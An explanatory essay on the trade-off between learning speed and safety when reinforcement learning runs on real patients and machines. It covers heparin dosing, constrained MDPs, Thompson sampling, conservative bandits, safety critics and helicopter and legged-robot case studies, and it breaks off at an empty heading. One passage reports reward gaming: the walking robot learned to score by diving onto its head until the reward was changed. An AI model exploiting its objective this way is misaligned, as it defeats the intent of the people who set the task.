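# Learning speed versus safety when reinforcement learning runs on real patients and machines

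## Exploration, learning speed and safety limits: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. It suits problems that require a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next, such as balancing a robot, running a cooling plant or adjusting a drug dose. The program learns by trial and error, and some of the errors do damage when it runs on a real patient or machine.

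Intensive-care doctors give heparin, a blood thinner, to patients with clots. Too little leaves the clot in place, too much can cause bleeding, and patients differ in how they respond. Doctors usually wait four to six hours after a dose to measure its effect with a blood test of clotting time. A program may have to choose the next dose before anyone knows how the patient responds. Lim, Park and Lee (2024), in *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies*, set up this decision as follows. The *state* is what the program observes about the patient, here sixteen measurements such as blood pressure, platelet count and creatinine. The *action* is one of six dose levels, starting at no heparin. The *reward* is close to +1 if the clotting time is between 60 and 100 seconds and close to −1 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that maps the state to an action, and learning means changing that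 rule to increase the total reward over the whole course of treatment.

Now suppose the third dose level looks best so far, but the program has almost no data on the fourth level in patients like this one. Giving the fourth would be *exploration*, which means taking an action partly to learn its effect rather than because it currently looks best. Without exploration, a program can settle on a mediocre dose for good, but exploring means sometimes giving a patient a dose that looked worse on the evidence. Lim and colleagues avoided exploring on patients by training their program on the hospital records of 1,838 people whom doctors had already treated.

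### Where the experience comes from

In *online learning*, the program updates its policy using the results of its own actions while it runs on the real system. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop in which the program acts with its latest policy, records what follows, improves the policy and acts again. Every new action is first tried on a real person or machine, and the early policies are the worst. The paper describes deploying a partly trained policy for medical treatment as "out of the question".

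*Offline learning* uses a fixed set of records from other people's decisions, as in the heparin work, so the program doesn't treat any patients while it trains. Medicine relies heavily on offline learning because randomised exploration is rarely ethical in patient care, as *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* notes.

Offline learning, however, avoids risk only during training. A policy that copied the records could not do better than the doctors in them, so a useful offline policy has to depart from the records somewhere, and there it proposes actions with little or no evidence behind them. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) identifies the key difficulty as estimating the value of combinations of state and action that are missing from the historical data. Because the program picks the action with the highest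 estimated value, it tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated, and it receives no real outcomes to correct those estimates.

Small errors can also compound, because one wrong action can take a policy into a situation its training data don't cover, where its usual error rate no longer applies. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result about imitation, in which a policy learns from examples of the correct action but still errs in 1% of the situations they cover. If the policy learns from the records alone, the best available bound on its total mistakes over H decisions grows with H² times the error rate. The bound grows only with H times the error rate if the policy can also train on the situations its own actions lead to. For 20 decisions, ignoring a constant, that is 4 mistakes against 0.2.

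Lim and colleagues dealt with this by restricting the choice of dose. A second network learned to imitate the clinicians, and the program could pick only doses that this network rated as reasonably likely compared with the clinicians' most likely choice. This keeps strange doses away from patients, but it also rules out any better dose that clinicians rarely gave. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, which also describes a treatment policy learned from past data, warns that such policies often do well in development but fail once deployed.

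*Training in simulation* means learning by trial and error on a computer model of the patient or machine. *SafeExplorer* (2026), for example, reduces the number of falls while a simulated walking robot learns, and leaves transfer to hardware for future work. Simulated falls damage no equipment, but the real robot still has to try the learned actions for the first time when its developers transfer the policy. Any resulting damage depends on how inaccurate the simulator was.

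A *fixed policy* is trained beforehand and does not change while in use. The term applies whatever the policy learned from, and early work on anaesthesia used fixed policies. A fixed policy never acts in order to learn, but it can still give a patient a dose that nobody has tried in that situation. If the dose is wrong, the policy will give it again to the next similar patient, because it does not change in response to results. So only online learning exposes people to untried actions as part of the learning itself. When a policy learns from records or simulation, that exposure begins when the policy is first used.

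### A limit on harm

A method has higher *sample efficiency* if it needs fewer real trials to reach a given performance. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) name sample efficiency and safety as the two barriers to training on a real system in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The two conflict because a learner gains the most information from trials it knows least about, and those are also the trials where it is least able to rule out a disaster. But faster learning can also be safer. A method that needs forty patients instead of four hundred exposes fewer people to its mistakes, and a restriction that slows learning can leave more patients on an inferior treatment in the meantime.

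A *safety constraint* is a limit on harm, or on the chance of harm, that the learner must respect. Subtracting harm from the reward is a simpler approach, but the penalty may not reflect how serious the harm is. The heparin reward, for example, gives clotting times of 110 and 200 seconds almost exactly the same score, −1, although the second is far more dangerous. A heavier penalty would fix the scoring but leave a deeper problem, which Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. A program that starts without knowledge learns to avoid a penalty by incurring it, and it has to break the limit often enough for the bad results to propagate into its estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that violations may be rare and catastrophic, in which case the program cannot rely on waiting for enough examples.

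The usual alternative is to write the limit down separately:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) and C(π) are the expected total reward and expected total cost over one episode, and d is the limit on that cost. An episode is one complete run, such as a course of treatment or a robot's attempt to cross a room. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average harm per episode is at most d.

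A limit on average cost can still allow a high cost for an individual patient. Suppose a heparin patient incurs a cost of 1 for every hour with a clotting time above 100 seconds, and the limit d is 2. If nine patients have no such hours and the tenth has twenty, the average is 2 and the policy passes. Vignola and colleagues, whose method uses this form of constraint, state that it does not cap the cost of every run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common formulations, and the strictest require the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability 1. They note that this usually gives more safety but a lower reward.

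To respect any such limit while learning, a program needs a *safe set*, meaning the actions or settings that meet the constraint according to current evidence. The set can't start empty. Without prior knowledge, nobody can certify any policy as safe, so Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one safe policy is available at the outset, for instance from old data or a simulator. The learner gathers evidence using policies already certified as safe and widens the set based on what it finds. Vignola and colleagues guarantee near-best performance only among the policies that the learner can reach this way. The guarantee does not extend to a better policy that lies beyond an unsafe region, however long the training lasts.

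### Three meanings of "safe"

The weakest safety guarantee in common use covers only the *final policy*. The policy meets the constraint once learning has converged, but it may violate the constraint during training. Wachi and colleagues put a large class of algorithms in this group because they aim for the required safety after convergence and only encourage it before. This may be enough for a program that trains in simulation, but it doesn't protect patients treated early in an online study.

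A different guarantee is that the *average over training* is safe. Suppose d is still 2 and four successive courses of treatment have expected costs of 4, 0, 4 and 0. The average is 2, so the guarantee holds. The caution in the second and fourth courses cancels the excess in the first and third. If only the excesses are counted, the total violation is 4. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) write that they do not consider such behaviour safe in practical applications, which seems right when each episode is a different person. According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), earlier algorithms of a widely used family guarantee only the safety of the average policy and can be fully unsafe in half of their episodes.

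The strongest promise is that *every step of training* is safe. Dalal and colleagues aim for this in systems such as data-centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must always stay below their thresholds. Their method predicts how a proposed action will change the temperature and, if the prediction crosses the limit, adjusts the action as little as needed to stay within it. This relies on the machine responding within one or a few steps, and they concede that the goal may be intractable where actions have long-term effects. Heparin dosing looks much closer to this harder case, because hours pass between the dose and the test.

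Some guarantees fall in between. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy in every training episode keeps its *expected* cost within d. That rules out the 4, 0, 4, 0 pattern, but an individual patient's actual cost can still exceed d by chance. A claim that an algorithm "learns safely" therefore means little unless its designers state which guarantee they mean and under what assumptions it holds.

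### Bandits and Thompson sampling

In the heparin problem, this hour's dose is still in the blood during the next hour. Many clinical trials have a simpler structure because each patient gets one treatment, and its effects don't carry over to the next patient. A *bandit*, named after the slot machine, is a learning problem with this simpler structure, in which each choice gives a reward and the learner treats later situations as unaffected by that choice.

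*Thompson sampling* is a way of exploring in a bandit. The chance that it picks an action equals the probability, given the data so far, that the action is the best one. According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing between two treatments, and it was the earliest rule for response-adaptive randomisation, which steers later patients towards the treatment that has done better.

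This invented example uses the standard set-up in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012). Each treatment starts with a belief written Beta(1,1), under which every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally plausible. Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. If treatment A has worked in three patients and failed in one, its belief is Beta(4,2). If treatment B has worked once and failed twice, its belief is Beta(2,3). For the next patient, the program draws a random success rate from each belief and gives the treatment with the higher draw. The probability that A is the better treatment is 5/6, or about 83%, so the next patient gets A with that probability. If the patient gets B and it works, the probability that the following patient gets A falls to about 74%. If B fails, it rises to about 90%.

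A greedy rule would be certain to give A to the next patient and might keep doing so, rejecting B because of results from only three people. Thompson sampling keeps giving B to some patients while there is a real chance that it is better, and phases it out as that chance disappears. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example in which the method chooses among three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It still explores the third action, whose value is uncertain, but almost never tries the second, which is very unlikely to be the best.

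Still, seven patients provide little evidence for odds of five to one. Thall and Wathen's 2007 version of the rule, which *Some Bayesian Perspectives* also describes, can make the odds less extreme by raising each probability to a power τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. With τ at one half, the 5/6 and 1/6 become roughly 69% and 31%; with τ at zero, both become 50%. Lowering τ gives more patients the treatment that currently looks worse, so the trial yields more information about it.

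*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* argues that if technology companies use Thompson sampling when only advertising revenue is at stake, the case for using it in trials, where it affects patients' outcomes, should be at least as strong. That may be true, but a treatment may take months to show its result, while a web page gets its clicks within seconds. A badly chosen treatment can also injure a patient, which is not a risk with advertisements.

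How well a bandit algorithm suits a drug trial depends on the trial's phase. A phase I trial gives a drug to a small number of people, mainly to find out what dose they can tolerate. Phase II tests it in a larger group of patients with the disease, looking for signs that it works and for its more common side effects. Phase III compares it with the standard treatment or a placebo, often in hundreds or thousands of patients, to establish whether it is good enough to use. The comparison of A and B above resembles a phase III trial. In phase I the options are doses of one drug, and researchers usually assume that the risk of serious side effects rises with the dose, so they can use a result at one dose to help estimate the risk at nearby doses. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2019) adapts Thompson sampling to use that ordering and finds other bandit algorithms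 better suited to phase III. Exploration also carries a different risk in phase I, because trying the next higher dose can mean giving a volunteer more of the drug than anyone has taken before.

Two questions apply to every restriction that researchers or engineers have placed on a learner of this kind. The first is how much the restriction reduced learning. Answering this properly requires a comparison with an unrestricted learner, which is easy to run in simulation but seldom acceptable on patients. The second is whether the researchers or engineers imposed the restriction after harm had occurred or in advance, to prevent harm they only expected.

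## What a safety limit costs in learning time

The average number of failures during learning is the number of trials multiplied by the risk of failure in each one. In an invented example, a program that explores freely needs 50 trials to find a good policy, and each trial carries a 4% risk of failure, so it fails twice on average. A restricted program avoids the riskier actions, so it learns more slowly and needs 500 trials. If the restriction cuts the risk to 0.2% per trial, the average falls to 1 failure, but if it cuts the risk only to 0.5%, the average rises to 2.5, which is worse than with no restriction. Because the restricted program needs ten times as many trials, it has fewer failures on average only if the restriction cuts the risk per trial by more than a factor of ten.

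This count treats all failures as equally bad, but a restriction that prevents deaths and causes a few more rashes may well be worthwhile. The count also leaves out people who stay on a worse treatment while the program is still learning. Suppose the best treatment helps 70% of patients and the current one helps 60%. The restricted program needs 450 extra patients, and if all of them get the current treatment, about 45 fewer people recover. Those 45 would not appear in a list of adverse events, because their care was no worse than usual.

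### How little a clean record proves

Nobody knows the risk per trial when learning starts, and a short run without harm barely narrows it down. If the risk is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 trials, this gives an upper bound of about 18%, so a treatment that injures more than one patient in six could still injure none of the first 15. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 trials without harm. The freely exploring program above, with its 4% risk per trial, would have a 54% chance of causing no harm in its first 15 trials.

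The restricted program has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its restriction was worthwhile at a risk of 0.2% and harmful at 0.5%, but bounding the risk at 0.2% takes about 1,500 clean trials, three times as many as the program needs to learn. The chance of 500 clean trials in a row is 37% at the lower risk and 8% at the higher one, so even a perfect record would leave some doubt about whether the restriction had helped. The formula also holds only if the risk stays constant. In online learning the policy keeps changing, so clean trials under an earlier policy are weaker evidence about the current one.

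### The price of allowing no violation

Theorists usually measure the cost of a safety constraint in samples, where one sample is one observation of what follows an action. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, work out how many samples a program needs before it can return a good policy. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards.) They consider two versions of the task. In both, the returned policy must earn a reward within ε of the best policy that meets the constraint. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the returned policy may miss the constraint by up to ε. Under *strict feasibility*, it may not miss it at all. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are:

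relaxed: S × A / ((1 − γ)³ × ε²)

strict: S × A / ((1 − γ)⁵ × ε² × ζ²)

S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Roughly 1/(1 − γ) future steps matter, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9. The Slater constant ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint. It is close to zero when even the safest policy barely meets the limit.

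The strict bound is 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) times the relaxed one. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, ruling out even small violations therefore takes about 100 times as many samples. If the room for manoeuvre halves to ζ = 0.5, the ratio rises to 400. The relaxed bound matches the known bound for problems with no constraint, so by this measure a safety limit requires almost no extra samples if the final policy may overstep it slightly.

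The extra samples are needed to judge policies close to the limit. The best policy is often right at the limit, and a small error in estimating its safety can rule it out, leaving the program with a policy that gets noticeably less reward. Vaswani and colleagues show that to keep that loss below ε, the program has to estimate the constraint to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ. In the example, that is ten times finer than ε, which takes a hundred times as many samples. They also prove a matching lower bound for the strict case, so no algorithm can remove the gap in the worst case.

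Both bounds cover only the final policy, not harm during training. Vaswani and colleagues assume a simulator that can show the outcome of any action in any state, and their algorithm samples every action in every state equally often. If it were run on patients, it would give the most dangerous dose as often as the safest.

In a follow-up without the simulator, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) let the program learn from its own actions in episodes of H steps. They find the same kind of gap, with SAH³/ε² episodes for the relaxed version and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for the strict one. For episodes of 20 steps and ζ = 2, the ratio is again 100. But the strict guarantee still applies only to the returned policy. During learning, the algorithm lowers the estimated cost of actions it has rarely tried, so they look safer than the data suggest, and it compensates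 by aiming at a tighter limit. Liu and colleagues also measure violations during training in a way that lets cautious episodes cancel dangerous ones, which is the weakness of the 4, 0, 4, 0 pattern in the previous section.

### Limits that apply during training

One way to protect the people treated early is to compare the program continually with ordinary practice. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the idea with a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its web page but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. The default action has an average reward of μ₀ per round. After every round t, the total expected reward so far must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where α is the fraction of the default's reward that the company can tolerate losing, here 0.1.

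The program tracks how far it is above this minimum and treats the surplus as a budget. If μ₀ is 0.5, the minimum rises by 0.45 per round while the default earns 0.5, so each round of the default adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried action might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.45, so the program has to play the default nine times before its first experiment. If the company tolerated a loss of only 1%, the wait would be 99 rounds. Later, as evidence accumulates that an alternative is good, the program can play it without drawing on the budget.

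Wu and colleagues measure the effect of this caution by *regret*, the gap between the reward the program earned and the reward from always choosing the best action. With K alternatives and n rounds, a standard bandit algorithm has a regret of about √(nK) at worst, leaving out constants and logarithms. Their algorithm adds about K/(αμ₀) to that. They also examine a cruder plan, in which the program plays only the default until it has built up enough margin above the safety limit to cover all its future experiments. This plan can multiply the standard algorithm's regret by 1/(αμ₀), or 20 with the numbers above.

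The loss added by a safety constraint matters much less in a long run than in a short one. With four alternatives, the extra term is about 80 and hardly grows with time. Over a million rounds, √(nK) is 2,000, so the added loss would make little difference on a busy website. Over 100 rounds, √(nK) is only 20, and the constraint becomes the main source of loss. Clinical trials tend to be closer to the 100-round case. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that respects the constraint must incur roughly this extra loss. In their simulations, with a default worth 0.5, one better action at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, the cautious algorithm did nearly as well as the unrestricted one once the run was long enough.

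The mathematics assumes that each action's average reward stays constant, with independent random noise around it. The method works almost as well when the default's average is unknown at the start. A more serious limitation for medicine is that the constraint applies only to the total reward, so it doesn't limit how bad any single outcome can be. A budget built up from ninety good outcomes would permit an action with a real chance of killing the next patient.

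The budget also works less well when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the default policy may not rebuild the budget immediately, because that policy's results depend on the state in which it takes over. If a program has given a patient far too much heparin, the doctors' usual dosing rule starts with a patient who may already be bleeding, and it will do worse than usual for some hours.

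Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, limit the chance of failure directly. Their program trains a second network, the *safety critic*, to estimate how likely an action is to end in failure. The training pushes the estimates up for actions that the current policy is likely to take but the data cover poorly. Before each step, the program draws an action from its policy and discards it if the critic's estimate is above a threshold. It draws up to 100 actions, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The method also keeps each policy update small, because the evidence about safety comes from the previous policy.

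They prove three results. First, with high probability, the chance of failure after every update stays below the chosen limit χ plus error terms that shrink with more data and smaller updates. Second, a stricter limit slows convergence. The bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks as updates accumulate, but the constraint adds a term that grows as χ gets smaller. Third, if the limit tightens at a suitable rate during training, the bound on total failures grows with the square root of the amount of data, so four times the data at most doubles the bound.

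The trade-off theorem is limited evidence that stricter safety limits slow learning. It gives only an upper bound on the slowdown, and χ enters the multiplier only as 1 − χ, which rises from 0.9 to 1 when the limit is tightened from 10% to zero. The simulations show the effect more directly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested five tasks, including a robot arm that had to push a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot that had to walk without falling. Stricter thresholds led to fewer failures and slower gains in reward.

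With the limit at 3%, however, the program's reward was comparable to or better than an unrestricted learner's, with far fewer failures. So a moderate limit can sacrifice almost no reward, at least in these simulations. A limit of zero did not produce zero failures, because the critic has to be trained on some failures before it can predict them. The average number of failures per episode dropped below the threshold after about 500 episodes. Such a start is tolerable in a simulator but would be unacceptable in almost any patient study.

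### Environments with traps

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the program can recover from every mistake. Such an environment is called *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. The assumption fails when a patient can die or a helicopter can be wrecked. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examine what happens to a thorough learner in such cases.

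"Thorough" here means *asymptotically optimal*. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate, the program must eventually act as well as possible from its current position. This requirement is weaker than it seems, because a program that has fallen into a trap still meets it. Its actions no longer affect how well it does, so any action is optimal.

They first show that a program can be optimal in every possible environment only if it never permanently stops trying any course of action. Suppose it tries one a hundred times, sees nothing good and gives up on it for ever. There is a possible environment that looks exactly the same up to that point, but in which the hundred-and-first attempt brings the maximum reward for the rest of time. The program would never find this out, so it would not be optimal in that environment.

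Suppose one of those courses of action has a 1% chance of destroying the program each time. The program's chance of having survived is 5% after 299 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. Since the attempts never stop, the program is certain to be destroyed eventually unless the destructive action becomes permanently unavailable. Cohen and colleagues call a program incapacitated if this happens, because it has lost powers that a capable agent would normally have. They prove that a program with the stronger kind of optimality will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for programs that are optimal only on average over time, including one based on Thompson sampling.

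The proof needs the No Heaven assumption, that no sequence of actions in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. That assumption seems safe enough, but the other conditions are much further from practice. The program has to run for an unlimited time and can't rule out any computable environment in advance. A trial with 200 patients stops long before the theorem applies, and pharmacologists can rule out the possibility that a lethal dose will turn out to be a cure on the next attempt. The result shows that a guarantee of finding the best policy in every possible environment is the wrong thing to ask for when some mistakes are permanent, but it does not show that a trial which explores will end in disaster.

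A program can give up that guarantee and stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always earns a reward of 0.5. A second action earns nothing at first but might start earning 1 at some unknown time. Testing the second action makes sense early on. After a failed test at step 100, the chance that it will ever earn 1 is less than 1%, and the expected value of another test is at most 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. The program then stops testing, so it may miss a better reward.

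### Asking for help

The other option is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues propose a program called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it calculates that it would learn a lot from watching. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control goes to zero. The proof is for an idealised program that starts by giving some probability to every computable environment and to the mentor's true policy, and no real computer could carry out its calculations exactly.

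Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace these beliefs with a simpler assumption about similar situations. In each round, the program sees a situation and can either act or ask the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round. The program tries to maximise the *product* of the payoffs, which is the chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe. If the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 99% in each round, the chance of getting through 100 rounds is 37%.

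Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average error per round go to zero, which is far too weak here. Suppose the average risk of catastrophe over T rounds is 1/√T. This shrinks towards zero as T grows, but over 10,000 rounds it is still 1% per round, or 100 expected catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the program's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's.

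In general, a program that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds will, in some situations, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not permanent, the gap between the program and the mentor can go to zero, along with the share of rounds in which the program asks for help.

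The assumption about similar situations, called *local generalisation*, is that if the mentor's action was right in one situation, it is almost as good in a similar one, and the loss grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two. In the heparin case, this means that the dose a doctor chose for one patient is nearly as safe for another with nearly the same measurements. The assumption could fail if the second patient had a recent head injury that none of the sixteen measurements captured.

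Plaut and colleagues' method requires less than the constrained methods above in some ways, because the program doesn't need a safe policy at the start, a fresh start after each episode or any observation of the harm it causes. But it does need a competent human mentor on call, and its safety guarantee is only as good as that person. Keeping it safe also takes up the mentor's time. A hospital wouldn't consider a program fast if it had to ask a doctor about 500 patients, though none of those patients would have to be experimented on.

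*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) later extended the approach to actions with permanent effects on the state. It proves that the total regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the running time, without any resets. This rules out falling into a trap early, since a trapped program would lose reward at every step and its regret would grow in proportion to the running time. The proof again relies on transferring knowledge between similar states.

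### Methods that claim both safety and speed

Researchers have recently tried to make programs safer without slowing their learning. One approach addresses programs that become too cautious on their own. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a program to cross a small grid-shaped island without stepping into the water. It received a penalty for every fall, and after enough early falls it rated nearly all squares as dangerous, including the safe ones. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start and didn't reliably reach the goal. When the researchers gave it each square's distance from the water, it explored more of the island and learned to cross.

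Real tasks don't provide that distance, so the method learns to predict it. After each episode, the program labels every state it visited with the number of steps that remained before something unsafe happened. A network learns from these labels to predict a probability for each range of steps in new states, and the policy receives the prediction as an extra input. This helps the policy distinguish dangerous states from safe ones, so that a few bad experiences don't lead it to avoid both. The method doesn't block any actions.

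Mani and colleagues tested this in simulations of a robot hand turning a pen, a car in traffic and two navigation tasks, with five runs each. Adding the predictions to existing algorithms made them safer during training and more sample-efficient. The method needs no earlier data, but it does need a signal that marks unsafe states, and it needs failures to learn from. Without the predictions, a standard constrained algorithm dropped the pen about 6,700 times during training, so even a method that greatly reduced that number would still be suitable only for simulation.

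Vignola and colleagues instead assume a good deal of knowledge at the start. Their program begins with a rough model of the machine, a known limit on the model's error, and a policy that must be safe for every version of the machine within that limit. It then draws plausible models at random and may try a new policy on the real machine only if the policy meets a slightly tightened safety constraint in all of them. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the real machine, so a policy that is safe in all of them should be safe in reality. As data come in, the plausible models become more alike, and the program can use policies it previously had to reject.

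The speed comes from how the program explores. Many algorithms add a reward bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and if the bonus is too large, the program wastes trials on states that don't matter. Vignola and colleagues instead require each episode to yield a minimum amount of information. If the policy that looks best already meets this minimum, the program uses it. Learning stops once no safe policy can meet the minimum. A lower minimum gives a better final policy but takes more episodes.

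They compared the method with *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier algorithm that spends a fixed number of episodes expanding the set of policies known to be safe before optimizing for reward. In a simulated task of swinging a pendulum upright, the new method reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first. On this task and a similar one with a pole on a cart, the new method stayed within the safety constraint throughout training and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked safety only in the average model broke the constraint on both tasks.

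These are small problems with five runs each, although Vignola and colleagues also tried a version of the method on a real model car. The proof can require a very large number of sampled models. They report that far fewer were enough in practice, so the experiments ran without the full guarantee. They also compared the method's speed with that of another safe learner, which does not measure how much the constraint itself slowed learning.

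Such comparisons also leave out what it took to acquire the starting knowledge. As and colleagues also assume a safe policy at the start. If that policy comes from recordings of a real system, the total should include any failures that occurred during the recorded trials.

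## Robots, helicopters and cooling plants that learned on the hardware

Helicopters, walking robots and cooling plants differ mainly in how much damage one failure does. A helicopter whose rotor breaks in flight is damaged beyond repair. A small robot that tips over on foam can stand up and try again. An overheated server room can damage equipment, but temperatures change slowly enough to leave some time to bring back the old controller. Engineers have therefore allowed no deliberate exploration on the helicopter, a full minute of random movement on the robot, and random changes within a safe range in the server room.

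### A pilot's demonstrations in place of exploration

By the early 2000s, theorists had algorithms that were guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. The best known, E³, steers the machine towards the situations it has the least data on until it has an accurate model of every situation it can reach, which for a helicopter includes those that end in a crash.

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, had already lost a helicopter to exploration, though no learning program was flying it. A human pilot was testing the limits of flight by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air. They proposed to drop deliberate exploration and start from a demonstration:

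1. A teacher performs the task, and the program records every state and action, along with the total reward.
2. The program fits a model of the machine to all the data so far and works out the best policy for that model.
3. The program runs this policy on the real machine. If it does about as well as the teacher, learning stops. Otherwise the program adds the new data to the old and returns to step 2.

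Every policy in this loop is the program's best current attempt at the task, but the program still learns because each failure exposes an error in the model. Suppose a new policy does clearly worse than the teacher on the real machine. The program could have chosen the teacher's policy instead, so the model must have predicted that the new one would do at least as well. The model is accurate about the teacher's policy, because the demonstrations cover the situations it leads to. The error must therefore be in the prediction for the new policy, and running that policy has just produced data from the situations the model gets wrong. The model can be wrong in only a limited number of ways, so the failures must eventually stop.

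The argument depends on a result called the Simulation Lemma, which explains why the model need not be accurate everywhere. Suppose the model's probabilities are off by at most ε in a certain set of situations, and a policy has at most a probability η of ever leaving that set. Over H steps, with a reward of at most R per step, the model's prediction of the policy's total reward is then off by at most

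H² × ε × R + η × H × R

With 20 steps, R = 1, ε = 0.001 and η = 0.01, the error is at most 0.6, out of a possible total of about 20. The program can therefore ignore any situation that neither the teacher nor a promising policy would reach, including most crashes.

Abbeel and Ng prove their result for two kinds of machine. The first has a finite number of states and actions. In the second, the next state is a linear function of the controls and of known features of the current state, plus random noise. This form fits a helicopter model used in earlier work. The reward must be known, and the program needs enough demonstrations and enough test runs of each policy. The teacher doesn't have to be good if the demonstrations visit the situations a good policy would lead to. With high probability, the final policy then comes within a chosen margin of the teacher's performance, though the theorem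 doesn't guarantee that it will do better than the teacher. The number of rounds grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

It also limits only how many rounds fail, not how badly, and one bad round can destroy a helicopter. The case for safety rests on flight experience instead. Abbeel and Ng report that none of the many dozens of best-attempt policies they had flown made the deliberate, jerky movements that the pilot had made. This is encouraging evidence, but it comes from only one team's flights.

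### A robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes

Engineers can train a robot without the teacher if it can survive a fall. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained the A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, to walk from scratch on real ground. Many earlier projects had trained in simulation instead. One of them used 1.2 billion samples for the same robot, equivalent to about four and a half months of continuous walking.

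Their algorithm, DroQ, uses an *actor* network to choose the joint positions and a *critic* network to predict the total reward that will follow. A standard version updates the critic once per action, but DroQ updates it 20 times to learn more from each step the robot takes. Training this much on so little data tends to make the critic overestimate the reward. DroQ counters this with regularisation, by switching off random parts of the network during training and rescaling its internal signals. In simulation, the 20 updates alone reduced the number of samples needed to about 30,000, and several kinds of regularisation each saved roughly 5,000 more. These savings came from extra computing, so the robot did not have to take greater risks.

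The robot moved at random for the first minute, and for the first few minutes it mostly shuffled backwards. After five minutes it could inch forward, after ten it took large steps but lost its balance, and after fifteen it had settled on a more cautious walk. Smith and colleagues trained it four times on foam tiles, and each time it learned to walk in under 20,000 samples, or about 20 minutes including interruptions. It also learned on a mattress, deep bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail.

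They did not report how many times the robot fell in the 20 minutes, which is the figure that would matter for a more fragile machine. The program ended an attempt when the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees, and a second policy, trained in earlier work, then stood it up again. Each failure therefore caused a delay of a few seconds, plus any wear that the foam and a printed protective shell did not prevent.

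The most important restriction kept each joint within 0.2 or 0.4 radians (about 11 or 23 degrees) of a default pose. In simulation, a program without this limit made no progress, while one with it trained steadily and reached the target speed. The limit sped up learning, probably because most of a joint's range is useless for walking and random movements across all of it almost never produce a step. Many roboticists also take the precaution of smoothing joint commands with a filter, but in the simulations this slowed learning because the robot's response then depended partly on older commands.

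Smith and colleagues tuned most of these settings in advance, but they changed two things after trouble on the real robot. They bent the legs more in the default pose because that led to fewer failures. They also changed the reward, which had originally measured speed in the direction the robot's body was pointing. The robot had learned to score well by diving onto its head, since its body then pointed at the ground and was moving towards it quickly. The new reward measured speed along the ground. Correcting a mistake afterwards is reasonable when it causes one fall on foam, but helicopter engineers can't work this way.

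### Preventing the falls

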